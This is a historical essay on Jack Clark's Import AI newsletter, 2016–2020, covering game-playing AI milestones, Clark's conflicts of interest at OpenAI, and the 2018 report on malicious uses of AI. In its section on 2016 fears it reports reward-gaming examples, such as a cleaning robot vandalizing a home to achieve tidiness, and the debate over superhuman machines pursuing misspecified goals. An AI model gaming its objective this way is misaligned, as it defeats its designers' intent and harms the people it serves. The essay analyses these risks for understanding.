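# Jack Clark's Import AI newsletter and AI risk, 2016–2020

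## The newsletter, its author and the parts of an issue

Import AI is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence research. Jack Clark, who still writes it, was a technology journalist when he sent the first issue on 1 August 2016. Three weeks later he told his readers that he was joining OpenAI, then a young nonprofit research company and now best known for ChatGPT. He handled its communications, later ran its policy work, and after 2020 co-founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's chief rivals. For a little over four years, he published his opinion of the week's developments in the field while working at a leading AI laboratory. The back issues, which are still online, are a dated record of how one insider presented sudden advances, misuse, Chinese research and the possibility of disaster, at a time when few people outside the field followed any of it.

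### From reporter to policy director

In *Things will be weird. Be not afraid*, the newsletter's current page for new subscribers, Clark describes himself as formerly the world's only distributed systems reporter, at The Register, and then the world's only neural network reporter, at Bloomberg. (Distributed systems are programs that run across many computers at once.) CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, uses the same wording in its biography of him. The description is partly a joke about narrow beats. His background shows in the early issues, where chips, cloud servers and free programming tools get about as much room as the science.

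*Issue 1* contained a handful of short items with links and many jokes. One joke was about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people could keep control of machines far more capable than themselves. Clark wrote that its greatest achievement of the past year was inventing the term "Vingean Reflection".

Clark moved to OpenAI on 22 August 2016. In *Issue 4*, he gave his new title as "Strategy and Communications Director" and said that the job "basically entails explaining AI to the world", meaning journalists, researchers, regulators and anyone else interested. He would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time.

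He kept that title for at least two years. It appears in a biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published with a hearing in April 2018, and in Smith (2018), an interview with Clark by a longtime New York Times journalist for the first episode of the podcast *Eye on A.I.* on 8 October 2018. He became policy director after that, but the biographies don't give the date. OECD's *Jack Clark*, an undated profile, has the new title. The change probably mattered less than it sounds, because the House biography already describes his work as AI policy and strategy. It also lists a task force on AI and national security and a talk on "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Still, until at least October 2018, the person writing the newsletter was also in charge of OpenAI's communications.

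The House biography put the newsletter's readership at "more than ten thousand experts" in April 2018. In 2022, after Clark had left OpenAI, OECD's *Jack Clark*, a speaker's profile for an event, gave more than 25,000. His own website now gives 70,000, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a 2026 page from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives more than 100,000. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, so these are best taken as Clark's own figures. Only the first dates from between 2016 and 2020, and it suggests a fairly small audience, largely of specialists. Remarks that now look like public warnings went mostly to people who already worked on AI or wrote about it.

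Clark says in *About* that he writes the newsletter because he thinks the greatest challenge of the century is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people. He believes that once more people understand what is going on, they will build whatever is needed to keep society stable. The biography under this statement runs to 2024, so the statement may not reflect his aim in 2016. Issue 1 opens by simply welcoming readers to "a newsletter about artificial intelligence". The closest early statement is the line in Issue 4 about explaining AI to the world, but that line describes his paid job.

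### What an issue contains

The format had settled by the spring of 2019. *Import AI 140*, sent out on 1 April 2019, contained eight items by Clark, a guest column and a short story. It appeared exactly 139 weeks after the first issue, so the numbering still matched a weekly schedule.

Each of the eight items has a headline, a one-line gloss between dots, a summary with figures, a comment and a link. The first is about CityFlow, a collection of video that the chip company Nvidia and two universities had released to help researchers write software that tracks cars across a city. Clark describes its contents (3.25 hours of footage from 40 cameras at 10 intersections, showing 666 vehicles). Then, under the heading "Why this matters", he complains that the paper hardly discusses surveillance, although police and intelligence agencies are sure to use the same technology. Most of his opinions appear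 in comments like this one.

He wrote the notes quickly. According to remarks in several issues, he was working on the Sunday before publication, and the haste sometimes shows. In Issue 140, he gives the source of one set of self-driving car data as Singapore and Boston in the subtitle, but as Singapore and San Francisco two paragraphs later. The notes are therefore good evidence of his first reactions, but not of his considered positions.

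In some issues, though not in 137 or 138, Clark's own items are followed by "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe", a column by a reader who had offered to cover policy. In Issue 140 it has two pieces, on Google's new ethics council and on an ethics board at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The last part of the newsletter is "Tech Tales", a page or so of science fiction. By 2019 Clark was ending each story with a list headed "Things that inspired this story", which usually names real technologies alongside books and moods.

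Issue 140 has no section of news from Clark's employer, OpenAI, though earlier issues regularly did. The section's heading, "OpenAI bits&pieces", first appears in Issue 12, in October 2016, above a report on a conference that OpenAI had hosted and a couple of research papers. Later sections carried job advertisements, talks and notices of testimony to the Senate. In Issue 19.5, a short special for a research conference in December 2016, Clark postponed the fiction but kept the OpenAI heading for one line saying that the company was at the conference. By March 2019 he was leaving the section out for weeks at a time, as in Issues 136 to 140.

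The fiction began in Issue 17, in November 2016, after Clark asked readers whether they wanted something "crazy&weird" and they voted yes. He had renamed it "Tech Tales" by Issue 24, in January 2017. The "Why this matters" notes and the guest column are harder to date. *Issue 29*, from February 2017, has neither, and Clark still puts his opinions wherever they occur to him. *Import AI #99*, from 2018, already uses the headline and one-line gloss of the later layout. The notes are in place by Issue 135, in February 2019, and the column by Issue 136, a week later.

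### Some terms, and what people feared in 2016

Clark mostly wrote for readers who knew the vocabulary, but in Issue 4 he explained a neural network as a stack of layers, each full of vessels joined by pipes. Liquid runs from the bottom to the top, then washes back down and changes a number attached to each vessel, and the process repeats.

Suppose a network is being trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The first layer receives a photograph as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies and adds what it receives, using its stored numbers, and passes the result to the next, until the last layer produces a guess. The training program compares the guess with the right answer, then works back through the layers, adjusting every stored number slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many thousands of photographs, the guesses become good.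 Because nobody has written down what a cat looks like, nobody can be sure what the network has learned to recognize. In Issue 29, Clark reported on programs that had seemed able to tell a person's gender from the iris, though many of them appeared to have learned to detect mascara.

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Doing this well takes more than memorizing common phrases. In Issue 139, in March 2019, Clark described an experiment by researchers from Facebook, the University of Amsterdam and a French brain-imaging centre, who looked inside such a model as it processed sentences like "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy". To predict "greets" and not "greet", the model has to retain the information that "boy" is singular through the words in between. The researchers found two units in the network that did this, although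 the network had been trained only to predict raw text.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, fixed tests that give each system a score. In Issue 140, Clark covered GLUE, a set of nine exercises in understanding English. A Stanford team had reached 83.2 on 20 March 2019, against 83.1 for the previous best system and 87.1 for people, and a system from the Chinese company Alibaba reached 83.3 shortly afterwards. Differences of 0.1 mean little. Much of the apparent skill on a benchmark may also be good guessing, as with GQA, covered in Issue 136, which asks questions about photographs, such as whether the napkin and the cup are the same colour. The best system that its makers tried got 54% right and people got 89%, but a program that was not given the photographs got 41% by exploiting which answers tend to go with which questions.

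Clark uses "compute" as a noun for the amount of computation that goes into training or running a system. Laboratories differ enormously in how much they can afford. In *Issue 10* (October 2016), Clark quotes Nando de Freitas of DeepMind, who pointed out that £20,000 bought three machines for AI research, while a typical company experiment used hundreds or thousands. François Chollet of Google replied that the shortage of good open data was more serious. By March 2019 Clark was writing of "big compute" and "small compute" players, and he counted OpenAI among the big ones.

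When people spoke in 2016 of a catastrophe caused by AI, they usually meant a future machine more capable than its makers and pursuing a goal they had specified badly. The mascara case shows the mechanism on a harmless scale: training rewards whatever scores well, which may differ from what the designers wanted. In Issue 24 Clark passed on an analogy he had heard, in which AI researchers are like the people who draft tax law and AI systems are like the multinational companies that obey its letter and defeat its purpose. Issue 29 has a household example, a cleaning robot that commits vandalism to achieve a tidy home. A machine that ran a power grid would do far more damage if it failed in this way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was thinking of that kind of case when he opened a centre for "human-compatible" AI in August 2016. The announcement, which Clark quoted in Issue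 5, described future systems that might control critical infrastructure and serve billions of people.

Prominent researchers thought this was far-fetched, and Clark set out their side in Issue 29. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, had said in mid-2016 that people clever enough to build a superhuman machine would probably not be stupid enough to give it unlimited power. Andrew Ng, who ran AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, called the money going to the problem a "massive misallocation of resources" and thought job losses were the real danger. Russell answered that famous physicists had once denied that their work could lead to nuclear weapons.

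Much of this dispute is about how machines come to have power. LeCun assumes that somebody decides, at a definite moment, how much power to give them. Russell's centre expected people to hand over a great deal anyway, one useful service at a time, in which case the good sense of the original builders offers less protection.

### Two cautions about the record

Clark had a stake in his subject, because OpenAI paid him to explain AI to the public while he wrote a newsletter in his spare time about which AI research mattered. He was open about this. In Issue 17, he worried that companies were hiring too many professors away from universities, and added that OpenAI was guilty of this too. When OpenAI released Universe, a platform for training AI systems on games and websites, he put it at the top of Issue 19, in December 2016, under a heading in capitals that marked this as a break from his normal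 practice.

But labels only cover announcements. In the next paragraph of Issue 19, Clark argues that training environments have replaced fixed datasets as what AI labs compete over, and his first reason is how much time OpenAI had spent building one. He may well have been right, and he lists similar projects at Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft. Still, a reader cannot tell how far his analysis led to his enthusiasm for the product, or how far the enthusiasm led to the analysis.

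The same goes for his interest in measuring progress. When Clark testified for OpenAI before a House subcommittee, "AI measurement and forecasting" was one of his three subjects (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He was also helping to run the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks such measurements, and reporting on them in the newsletter.

The conflict of interest can push toward alarm as well as optimism. A communications director for an AI laboratory benefits when people find the technology exciting, and also when the laboratory looks responsible about its dangers. So an alarming passage in Import AI does not count as testimony against his employer's interest, as it might if the company had gained only from optimism. At least once, Clark formally separated his own views from OpenAI's. A press article excerpted in the comments on his *About* page quotes him on a paper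 he had first flagged in the newsletter, and notes that Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was "speaking in a personal capacity".

The other caution is that Clark did not write everything under his byline. The online archive puts "by Jack Clark" at the top of every issue. Van der Merwe's column has its own credit line, in which Clark says that he edits it lightly and takes "all blame", but a sentence copied out of the column loses that credit. For example, van der Merwe wrote the passage in Issue 139 about Bill Gates, who had compared AI to nuclear fission in its promise and its danger. The headings don't reliably identify the writer, because van der Merwe's comments usually begin "Why it matters" and Clark sometimes used the same words, as he did in Issue 136 in an item about a set of chest X-rays. Clark did not write all the fiction either; a reader named Jack Galler wrote the story in Issue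 19.

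## Machines that learned to play games, 2016–2019

When Clark announced Universe in December 2016, he claimed that laboratories now competed over "environments and computation, rather than static datasets", which was also a forecast. Clark wrote in Issue 19 that data had been crucial to AI while researchers were mainly training classifiers, programs that label pictures or sentences. But the field was moving on to agents, programs that take actions and then have to deal with the results. A fixed set of labelled examples is of limited use to an agent, because what it encounters next depends on what it has just done. An agent needs an environment to act in, and most of the rival projects Clark listed used games: StarCraft, a science-fiction war game, at Facebook, its sequel StarCraft II at DeepMind, and Minecraft at Microsoft.

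Games suit reinforcement learning, the usual method for training agents. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for successes such as scoring a point or winning a game, and adjusts its neural network to make the actions that led to the reward more likely. This takes an enormous number of attempts, but a computer can play a game day and night, and nobody gets hurt when the program makes a mistake. In a two-sided game, the program can also play against copies of itself, which researchers call self-play, so its opponent is always about as good as it is.

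Between 2017 and early 2019, this approach produced several capability jumps, or results much better than recent systems had led people to expect. Some came from OpenAI, Clark's employer, and some from DeepMind, its main rival, so he was reporting on both.

### Go and Dota 2 in 2017

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol in 2016. In May 2017 it beat the world champion, Ke Jie, 3–0 in China. The original AlphaGo had learned from tens of thousands of human games. It used two neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and it looked ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explored the lines of play that seemed promising.

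Another win was no great surprise after Lee's defeat, and in Issue 44 Clark was more interested in the hardware. The new version ran on a single board of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and needed a tenth of the computation its predecessor had used while playing. He saw this as a sign of both good engineering and "dawning intelligence from greater algorithms". The second is a large claim to base on a reduction in computation, and the reduction applied only to playing, not to training. In December, the headline of Issue 72, *A megacity-sized self-driving car dataset* (2017), mentioned the 5,000 TPUs behind AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess.

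Clark also reported that the Chinese state cut coverage of the match shortly after the first game began, for political reasons he couldn't determine. Two months later, in *China launches a national AI strategy following AlphaGo 'Sputnik moment'* (2017), he treated the match as a cause of China's new AI policy.

On 11 August 2017, an OpenAI bot beat Dendi, a well-known Dota 2 professional, in a best-of-three match on the main stage of The International, the game's annual championship. Dota 2 is an online battle game normally played by two teams of five, but the bot played a one-against-one version. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), that the bot had gone undefeated against many top professionals that week. It had learned "from scratch by self-play", without copying human games or using tree search.

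Clark covered this in one sentence and a link, in the OpenAI section near the end of Issue 55. He wrote that the bot was trained "predominantly" by self-play, which is more careful than OpenAI's wording. The issue had much more about StarCraft. Facebook and DeepMind had each just released about 50,000 recorded human games of it for researchers to use.

A week later, in Issue 56, Clark returned to Dota under the heading "Exponential improvement and self-play". OpenAI's follow-up, *More on Dota 2* (2017), opened with the claim that self-play can take a system from far below human level to superhuman, given enough compute. Clark repeated the claim but added that it held "within certain narrow domains", a limit missing from OpenAI's opening lines. He added, "A taste of things to come, I think." He sounds excited but doesn't say whether he welcomes what is coming.

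In Issues 55 and 56, Clark left out an argument already going on among researchers. TWIML AI's *Bits & Bytes*, another machine learning newsletter, mentioned a debate over whether the bot's hard-coded rules took away from the victory. People also questioned the bot's use of a programming interface that supplied information directly from the game, where a human player has to read the screen.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced on 18 October 2017, started with the rules of Go and no human games. At first it played more or less at random. Before each move, it looked ahead with a tree search guided by its neural network, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict who had won. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples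 to learn from.

Within 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero was good enough to beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to zero, according to a BBC report quoted in CSAR's *Google DeepMind and AlphaGo Zero* (2017). It surpassed every earlier version in 40 days, after playing millions of games against itself, the American Go E-Journal reported in *Self-taught AlphaGo Zero bests all previous versions in record time* (2017).

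Clark covered it in Issue 65, *Berkeley teaches robots to predict the world around them* (2017). He gave none of those figures, although he was most intrigued by "how rapidly it goes from nothing to something via self-play". He compared it with OpenAI's Dota bot, which he said had gone from below human level to above it "in a few days" through self-play. OpenAI's own account gave a month for the climb from barely matching one high-ranked player to beating the top professionals. Clark, who worked at OpenAI, made the result sound more sudden than the company had, though some of the difference may depend on where one sets the human level.

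The item was headed "Intelligence explosions", a phrase from the literature on catastrophe. It refers to a machine that designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until the result is far beyond human ability. AlphaGo Zero only got better at one game, and it couldn't rewrite the program that people had written for it. Clark neither explained the phrase nor told readers whether to worry. He came closer to doing both further down, in the OpenAI section, where he linked to a Wall Street Journal article by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, headed "Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat". He wrote there that sudden gains from self-play could help people reason about futuristic AI systems.

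Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was far more pessimistic about the same kind of evidence. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, published two days before DeepMind's result, reprinted a passage in which he counted AlphaGo among several "maybe/maybe-not shots across the bow". He argued that each breakthrough leaves people as ignorant as before about how many more are needed, so anyone who waits for a clear signal will act too late or never. If he was right, readers could not use Clark's reports as an alarm, however accurate they were. Clark did not discuss the argument in Issue 65.

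### Teams of agents, and StarCraft II

By the following summer, OpenAI had moved on to the full game. OpenAI (2018) reported on 25 June that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had started to beat amateur teams at Dota 2, with some restrictions on play. The company hoped to beat top professionals at The International in August. (OpenAI Five lost both its matches there.)

In Issue 101, about a week after the announcement, Clark again covered it in one sentence, which described an update on "our Dota project" to train systems to beat humans at a difficult strategy game. He didn't mention the wins over amateurs or the restrictions, so readers had to follow the link to learn the result.

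The next issue had a full item on a similar project at DeepMind, which had trained teams of agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III. A population of agents trained over about 450,000 games, and each developed its own internal rewards for progress towards winning. Two professional games testers played against a fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers still won only 25% of their games and drew 6.3%, though they slowly learned to exploit the agents' weaknesses on maps that stayed the same.

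Clark wrote that progress had been so quick that such results could seem "weirdly unremarkable" to readers. He thought that reaction would be a mistake, because teamwork had appeared to require special human abilities. He concluded from Capture the Flag and Dota that existing techniques, trained at large scale, could beat talented people at team games. The Dota evidence at that point was a set of wins over amateur and semi-professional teams.

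StarCraft II was harder in some ways. Players build an economy and command an army in real time, and they can't see what the enemy is doing unless they send scouts. Clark reported in Issue 45, in June 2017, that 352 AI researchers surveyed expected AI to beat StarCraft in 2022. On 24 January 2019, DeepMind showed a program that could beat professionals. In its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind called the game a "grand challenge" for AI research.

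AlphaStar began by imitating recordings of human games. DeepMind then put many versions of it into a league, where they played one another and the successful ones produced new competitors. DeepMind gave them different goals so that they wouldn't all play alike. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of opponents by building more of one kind of unit.

AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each, as Stokel-Walker reported in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (2019). Clark wrote in Issue 131 that it had won five matches against a highly ranked professional, though he gave the right total, 10–0, further down the same item. He promised a longer write-up once DeepMind had published the technical details. For the moment, he took the result as confirmation that "relatively simple AI techniques" could be scaled up to handle games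 with hidden information. He expected companies to keep "growing populations of very powerful and increasingly general agents", but did not discuss whether this would be safe, or mention the researchers' forecast, which the program had beaten by about three years if these matches count as beating StarCraft.

Clark also covered a criticism by Aleksi Pietikainen, who had argued that DeepMind's AlphaStar might have won its games through bursts of extremely fast, precise actions, where a human would have needed better judgement. Clark said this showed how hard it is to evaluate AI systems, and wondered whether DeepMind could slow the program down enough for it to learn to outwit people. He also noted that the winning versions could see everything on the map outside the hidden areas, while a version restricted to a more human view had lost to a professional.

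StarCraft players thought that last point mattered a good deal. The community site TL.net headlined its report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019). One reader replied that a fairer summary would be 10–0 with the whole-map view and 0–1 with the human view. One game under the fairer conditions is too little to go on either way. Stronger evidence came later, when AlphaStar played on the game's ordinary online network and reached Grandmaster, the top rank, according to *Take That, Humans*. By October 2019 it could beat nearly every human player, as Kahn reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* (2019).

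AlphaStar also counts against part of Clark's forecast in Issue 19. It needed an environment and a great deal of computation, as he had predicted, but it started from a fixed dataset of human games. Later language models learned from fixed collections of text. Clark was right about computation, but his case for environments over datasets held mainly for game-playing agents like AlphaStar.

### OpenAI's results and DeepMind's

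Clark gave DeepMind's game results full items, with an interpretation and usually some figures. He gave OpenAI's game work a sentence or a short paragraph near the end of an issue, except for Universe, which he put at the top. This brevity was probably partly restraint. He ran the OpenAI news under a heading that identified it as his employer's, and he didn't promote it at length.

But a short notice leaves out the objections along with the praise. The Dota bot in 2017 and AlphaStar in 2019 raised much the same question of whether the program played better or had access to the game that no human has. Clark put this question to his readers about DeepMind's AlphaStar, but not about OpenAI's Dota bot in the two issues that followed its win. DeepMind's work therefore got more scrutiny than OpenAI's, though this need not have been favouritism, because the newsletter had changed by 2019 and most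 items then carried a comment.

His standards could also shift within a single issue. Issue 131 covers a system that researchers at the Chinese phone company Vivo had trained to play King of Glory, a game similar to Dota. It beat the game's built-in opponents up to medium level in one-against-one matches, but could reliably beat only the weakest in five-a-side matches. Clark found the work less impressive because the system relied on imitating people, which spares a program much of the difficulty of finding good strategies for itself. He called this a matter of personal taste. Yet a few paragraphs earlier he had singled out AlphaStar's use of imitation as one of its more interesting features. OpenAI's Dota bot had learned without imitation, so his taste happened to favour the method used at his own company. This is a small example, and it is also consistent with an honest preference.

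### Whether games say anything about the real world

A broader doubt about all these results was whether they advanced machine learning. The day after the first Dota win, Irpan (2017) called the result awesome in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, but answered "Maybe" to the question of whether it was a step forward for the field. He wrote that researchers build game-playing programs to prove that a computer can beat people at the game and to develop new techniques. A victory alone establishes only that the computer can win.

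The rules of Go never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can simulate the game perfectly for millions of practice rounds. A robot in a kitchen has none of these advantages. In Issue 45, published in 2017, Clark linked to an article by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, about what AlphaGo could do and what it might struggle with. He titled the item "AlphaGO versus the real world" and gave no opinion of his own.

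Issue 65 described research that came closer to an answer, although Clark did not connect it with AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI researchers were training robots in simulation while randomly varying friction, mass and other physical properties. A program that has handled thousands of slightly different simulated worlds is more likely to handle the real one. If this works, skills learned in simulation can be useful outside it, at least for tasks that people can simulate reasonably well.

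In Issue 101 Clark accepted much of the criticism. He wrote that researchers often tested a program on levels similar or even identical to the ones it had trained on, which made it hard to tell real improvement from overfitting, in this case memorizing the levels. He was discussing an experiment by the IT University of Copenhagen and New York University in which a computer generated new levels and made them harder as the program improved.

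He came back to the problem in February 2019, when Issue 132 opened with Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game that had frustrated researchers for years. The player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, so a program that learns from rewards has almost nothing to learn from. Clark had called the game "notoriously tough" in Issue 99, in June 2018, but later that year OpenAI and Uber both produced programs that matched human scores. In Issue 132 he wrote, "Now that Montezuma has been solved, we need to move on."

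Clark's candidate for the next test was the Obstacle Tower, a game from the software company Unity in which a program climbs through newly generated floors. People reached the 15th floor on average, while two standard learning programs, PPO and Rainbow, reached only about the fifth. In a harder version, with floors and a visual style not seen in training, people still reached the ninth floor, while PPO averaged 0.6 floors and Rainbow 1.6. Unity and Google were offering $10,000 to the winner of a contest to do better. He liked the test because it was hard enough to require new ideas but easy enough for existing programs to make some progress.

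These numbers support the sceptics more than Clark acknowledged. PPO was also the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, as he had mentioned a week earlier in the item on Vivo. With enough practice at Dota, it could beat teams of people, but it hardly got off the ground floor when the surroundings were unfamiliar. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had used far more computation on Dota than is normal for a baseline. Still, it suggests that the victories showed what large amounts of practice could achieve in one setting, but showed much less about how a program would manage in another.

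In this item, Clark treated a sudden advance as a measurement problem, with researchers needing a new test now that they had beaten the old one. He didn't ask what it meant that, within a single year, more than one group had beaten a game that had "loomed large" in research for many years.

### From StarCraft to the Army

Only one of Clark's reports on these games, the July 2018 item on Capture the Flag, contained a plain warning. He wrote that Capture the Flag, Dota and StarCraft had "a more militaristic flavor" than earlier AI research, and that researchers would have to think harder about how they presented such results and about "which other actors may be inspired" by them. He was worried about those other actors, not about machines escaping control. He named work by his employer, OpenAI, alongside DeepMind's. This is the best evidence that his job did not stop him from criticizing OpenAI's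 research, though he did so in an item about another lab's work.

An example appeared within a year in Issue 151, *US Army trains StarCraft II AI* (June 2019). Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory wanted people to be able to steer a learning program with spoken orders. They trained a neural network to represent a command such as "build marines" and the matching situation in the game as similar sets of numbers. The program could then earn a reward for bringing about the situation the command described, so nobody had to write a separate scoring rule for every order. The researchers tried this on one small exercise within StarCraft II, in which the player has to produce as many soldiers as possible.

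Clark expected more armed forces to use StarCraft II as a testing ground, because the game involves logistics, supply and the deployment of forces. The Army's experiment was far from a weapon, and he didn't present it as one. He was alarmed instead by the item above it, on small drones that could dodge thrown objects, which he thought would change warfare between unequal opponents "in profound ways". His only comment on the Army's use of the game was that it was "interesting to see how military organizations think about this problem", and he did not mention his warning of the previous July.

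## Faked media, phishing and the 2018 report on malicious use

Clark's warnings about misuse began before the one in July 2018 about who might copy game-playing research, though the early ones were light-hearted. In Issue 4 of *Import AI*, in August 2016, he told readers under the heading "Don't believe what you see" that new techniques were making images and video much easier to manipulate. He expected "new forms of propaganda, art and, of course, memes".

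His main example was Face2Face, which researchers had demonstrated earlier that year. The program fits three-dimensional models to the faces of a person in front of a camera and a person in an existing video. It then transfers the live person's expressions to the filmed person and redraws the video to match. Clark wrote that users could literally put words into someone else's mouth, which was an overstatement because Face2Face moved the mouth but did not change the voice. He went straight on to a method by Abe Davis, a doctoral student at MIT, for animating an object after filming its tiny vibrations, and suggested that people might use it to check bridges or add special effects to films.

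In December 2016, Clark wrote in Issue 19 of *Import AI* that AI-generated images were "sitting on a heck of a Moore's Law-style curve". (Moore's Law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years.) He had compared pictures that a new program made from captions with the best from a year earlier. The improvement was obvious, but two points in time weren't enough to show a trend like that, and he didn't say what was supposed to be doubling. He also didn't mention misuse. A few lines later he joked that readers should use a new dataset of CNN articles to generate an alternative to reality. In a special issue later that week, he wrote that fake news had played a role in the previous month's US presidential election, and he reported on a contest, with $2,000 in prizes, for software that could spot it. He didn't connect fake news with the AI-generated pictures.

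On 1 May 2017, Clark (2017) reported in *Import AI Newsletter 40* that Lyrebird, a startup from the University of Montreal, could imitate a voice from as little as a minute of audio. Its demonstrations included invented speeches by Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Lyrebird supplied the voice that Face2Face had lacked. Clark suggested combining Lyrebird's technology with pix2pix, a program that learns from pairs of pictures how to turn one kind of image into another, so that anyone could make a politician into a video "meat puppet". "Propaganda will never be the same," he wrote. Five months earlier, in Issue 18, he had welcomed the same image technique, which could turn a drawing of a handbag into something like a photograph, as a tool for artists.

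The figure of one minute came from Lyrebird's website, and Clark's later items suggest that he had accepted it too readily. At Christmas 2017, in his headline for Issue 74 (2017), he still wrote that speech would "soon be spoofable" because of Tacotron 2, a Google program that reads text aloud. Two months later, in *Import AI #83*, Clark (2018) covered a Baidu method that adapts a network trained on many voices to a new speaker from a few recordings. The best versions needed a hundred samples and still sounded "like a troll speaking from the bottom of a well".

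By now Clark could describe a specific attack, in which someone hacks a device, records a person speaking near it, and uses the recording to train a speech system that can say anything in that person's voice. He thought ordinary people, as well as intelligence agencies, would have to worry about this, though not until computing power had grown further.

Eleven weeks later, in Issue 94 (2018), Clark reported that Microsoft would soon sell a "Custom Voice" service to businesses, and announced that commercial voice cloning had arrived. This differs somewhat from the threat he had described, because a company that wants a voice for its app can pay an actor to record as much as it needs, while an impostor has to use whatever recordings he can get.

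### The report of February 2018

Directly above the Baidu item in Issue 83, under the heading "IMPENDING PROBLEM KLAXON", Clark introduced a report he had helped to write. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had come out six days earlier, on 20 February. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions and grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford and months of further research, according to *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI* (Cussins, 2018). The institutions included OpenAI, research centres on catastrophic risk at Oxford and Cambridge, the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

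*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* sorts threats into three domains. Digital threats are attacks on computers and the people who use them, such as phishing, in which a criminal sends a message to trick someone into giving away a password. Physical threats involve drones and other machines that an attacker owns or takes over. Political threats include surveillance, propaganda and deception, such as faked video.

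The argument in all three depends largely on cost. A phishing message written for one victim works better than a generic one, but somebody has to study the victim and write it. If software can do that work, a criminal can send thousands of personalized messages for little more than the price of one. OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a summary signed by Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, adds that AI creates new kinds of attack and makes attackers harder to identify.

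The summary also describes imagined cases. Criminals use AI-written advertisements to lure the administrator of a security system. Others find new ways into computers by using neural networks to improve "fuzzing", which means feeding a program strange inputs until it breaks. A government arrests people because a surveillance system has predicted that they will cause trouble. Somebody hacks a cleaning robot and makes it carry a bomb to an important person, which is deliberate misuse, unlike the case of the badly instructed cleaning robot in Issue 29.

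Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations:

- Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses of AI.
- AI researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. They should let it influence what they study and what norms they follow, and should alert the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application.
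- The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
- More kinds of people, with more kinds of expertise, should take part in the discussion.

OpenAI's summary lists only three recommendations, because it combines the advice about policymakers with the advice about dual-use research. But its suggestions for researchers are more specific, such as assessing the risks of work before publishing it or sharing sensitive results with a small group of trusted organizations. A year later OpenAI cited the danger of misuse when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2.

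The advice to learn from computer security is the most practical of the four recommendations, but early warning would help defenders much less against some of the attacks in the report than it does with software. Researchers who find a flaw in a program commonly tell the manufacturer in confidence, and the manufacturer repairs it before they publish. This works because the manufacturer can send the repair to every user. Nobody can do the same for people's habit of trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" discusses the long-term balance between attackers and defenders but, as its abstract says, does not settle it.

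Early press coverage concentrated on the report's advice about publishing research. An article posted by CNAS (2018) opened by describing a small drone, sold as a kind of flying selfie stick, that locks on to a person and is very hard to shake off. The article called the report one of the first efforts to tackle the threats "head-on" and summarized part of the report's advice as not spreading research widely until its risks are well understood. CNAS was one of the institutions behind the report, so it had reason to post friendly coverage.

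Clark disclosed his part in the report in Issue 83, writing that "a bunch of people (including me)" had spent the last year on it. This was honest but modest, since the title page lists 26 authors in order of contribution and Clark is third. He also recommended OpenAI's summary without mentioning that he had co-written it.

Clark said almost nothing about the report's contents and mentioned none of its three domains or four recommendations. He argued instead that AI runs on ordinary hardware and mostly free software, and improves through research that anyone can read. He judged it "somewhat acceptable" for the field to publish everything in 2018, but "probably unacceptable" once computing power and algorithms had improved some more. He did not say how readers would know when that point had come. He thought there was only a limited time to act before "dangerous things start happening", offered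 to hold events on the subject, and invited readers to get in touch.

### "Omni-use"

In the same item, Clark wrote that AI "is more than a 'dual-use' technology, it's an omni-use technology". He went on using the word "omni-use", which probably first appeared in the newsletter in issue 83, since none of the three previous issues contains it. Six days earlier, in OpenAI's summary of the report, Clark and his co-authors had asked the field to acknowledge AI's "dual-use nature" and had not used the new word.

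"Dual-use" has a fairly definite meaning, though people stretch it from civilian and military uses to helpful and harmful ones. Governments list dual-use technologies and control their export. Clark never defined "omni-use" as exactly, but he seems to have meant that AI has too many uses for anyone to divide them into good and bad. He concluded that regulating AI to stop bad people from doing bad things with it was "(mostly) a non-starter", so the field needed new forms of governance, community norms and standards for sharing information.

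The word "omni-use" spread a little. A later article, excerpted in the comments under Issue 83, explains it as meaning that AI can influence all elements of life, then warns of exaggerated promises inspired by science fiction. Used that way, the word is close to meaning "important". Clark also kept using the older term, "dual-use". Six months later, in Issue 110 of *Import AI*, he put the heading "AI and Dual-Use" over remarks by Amandeep Gill, who was chairing United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

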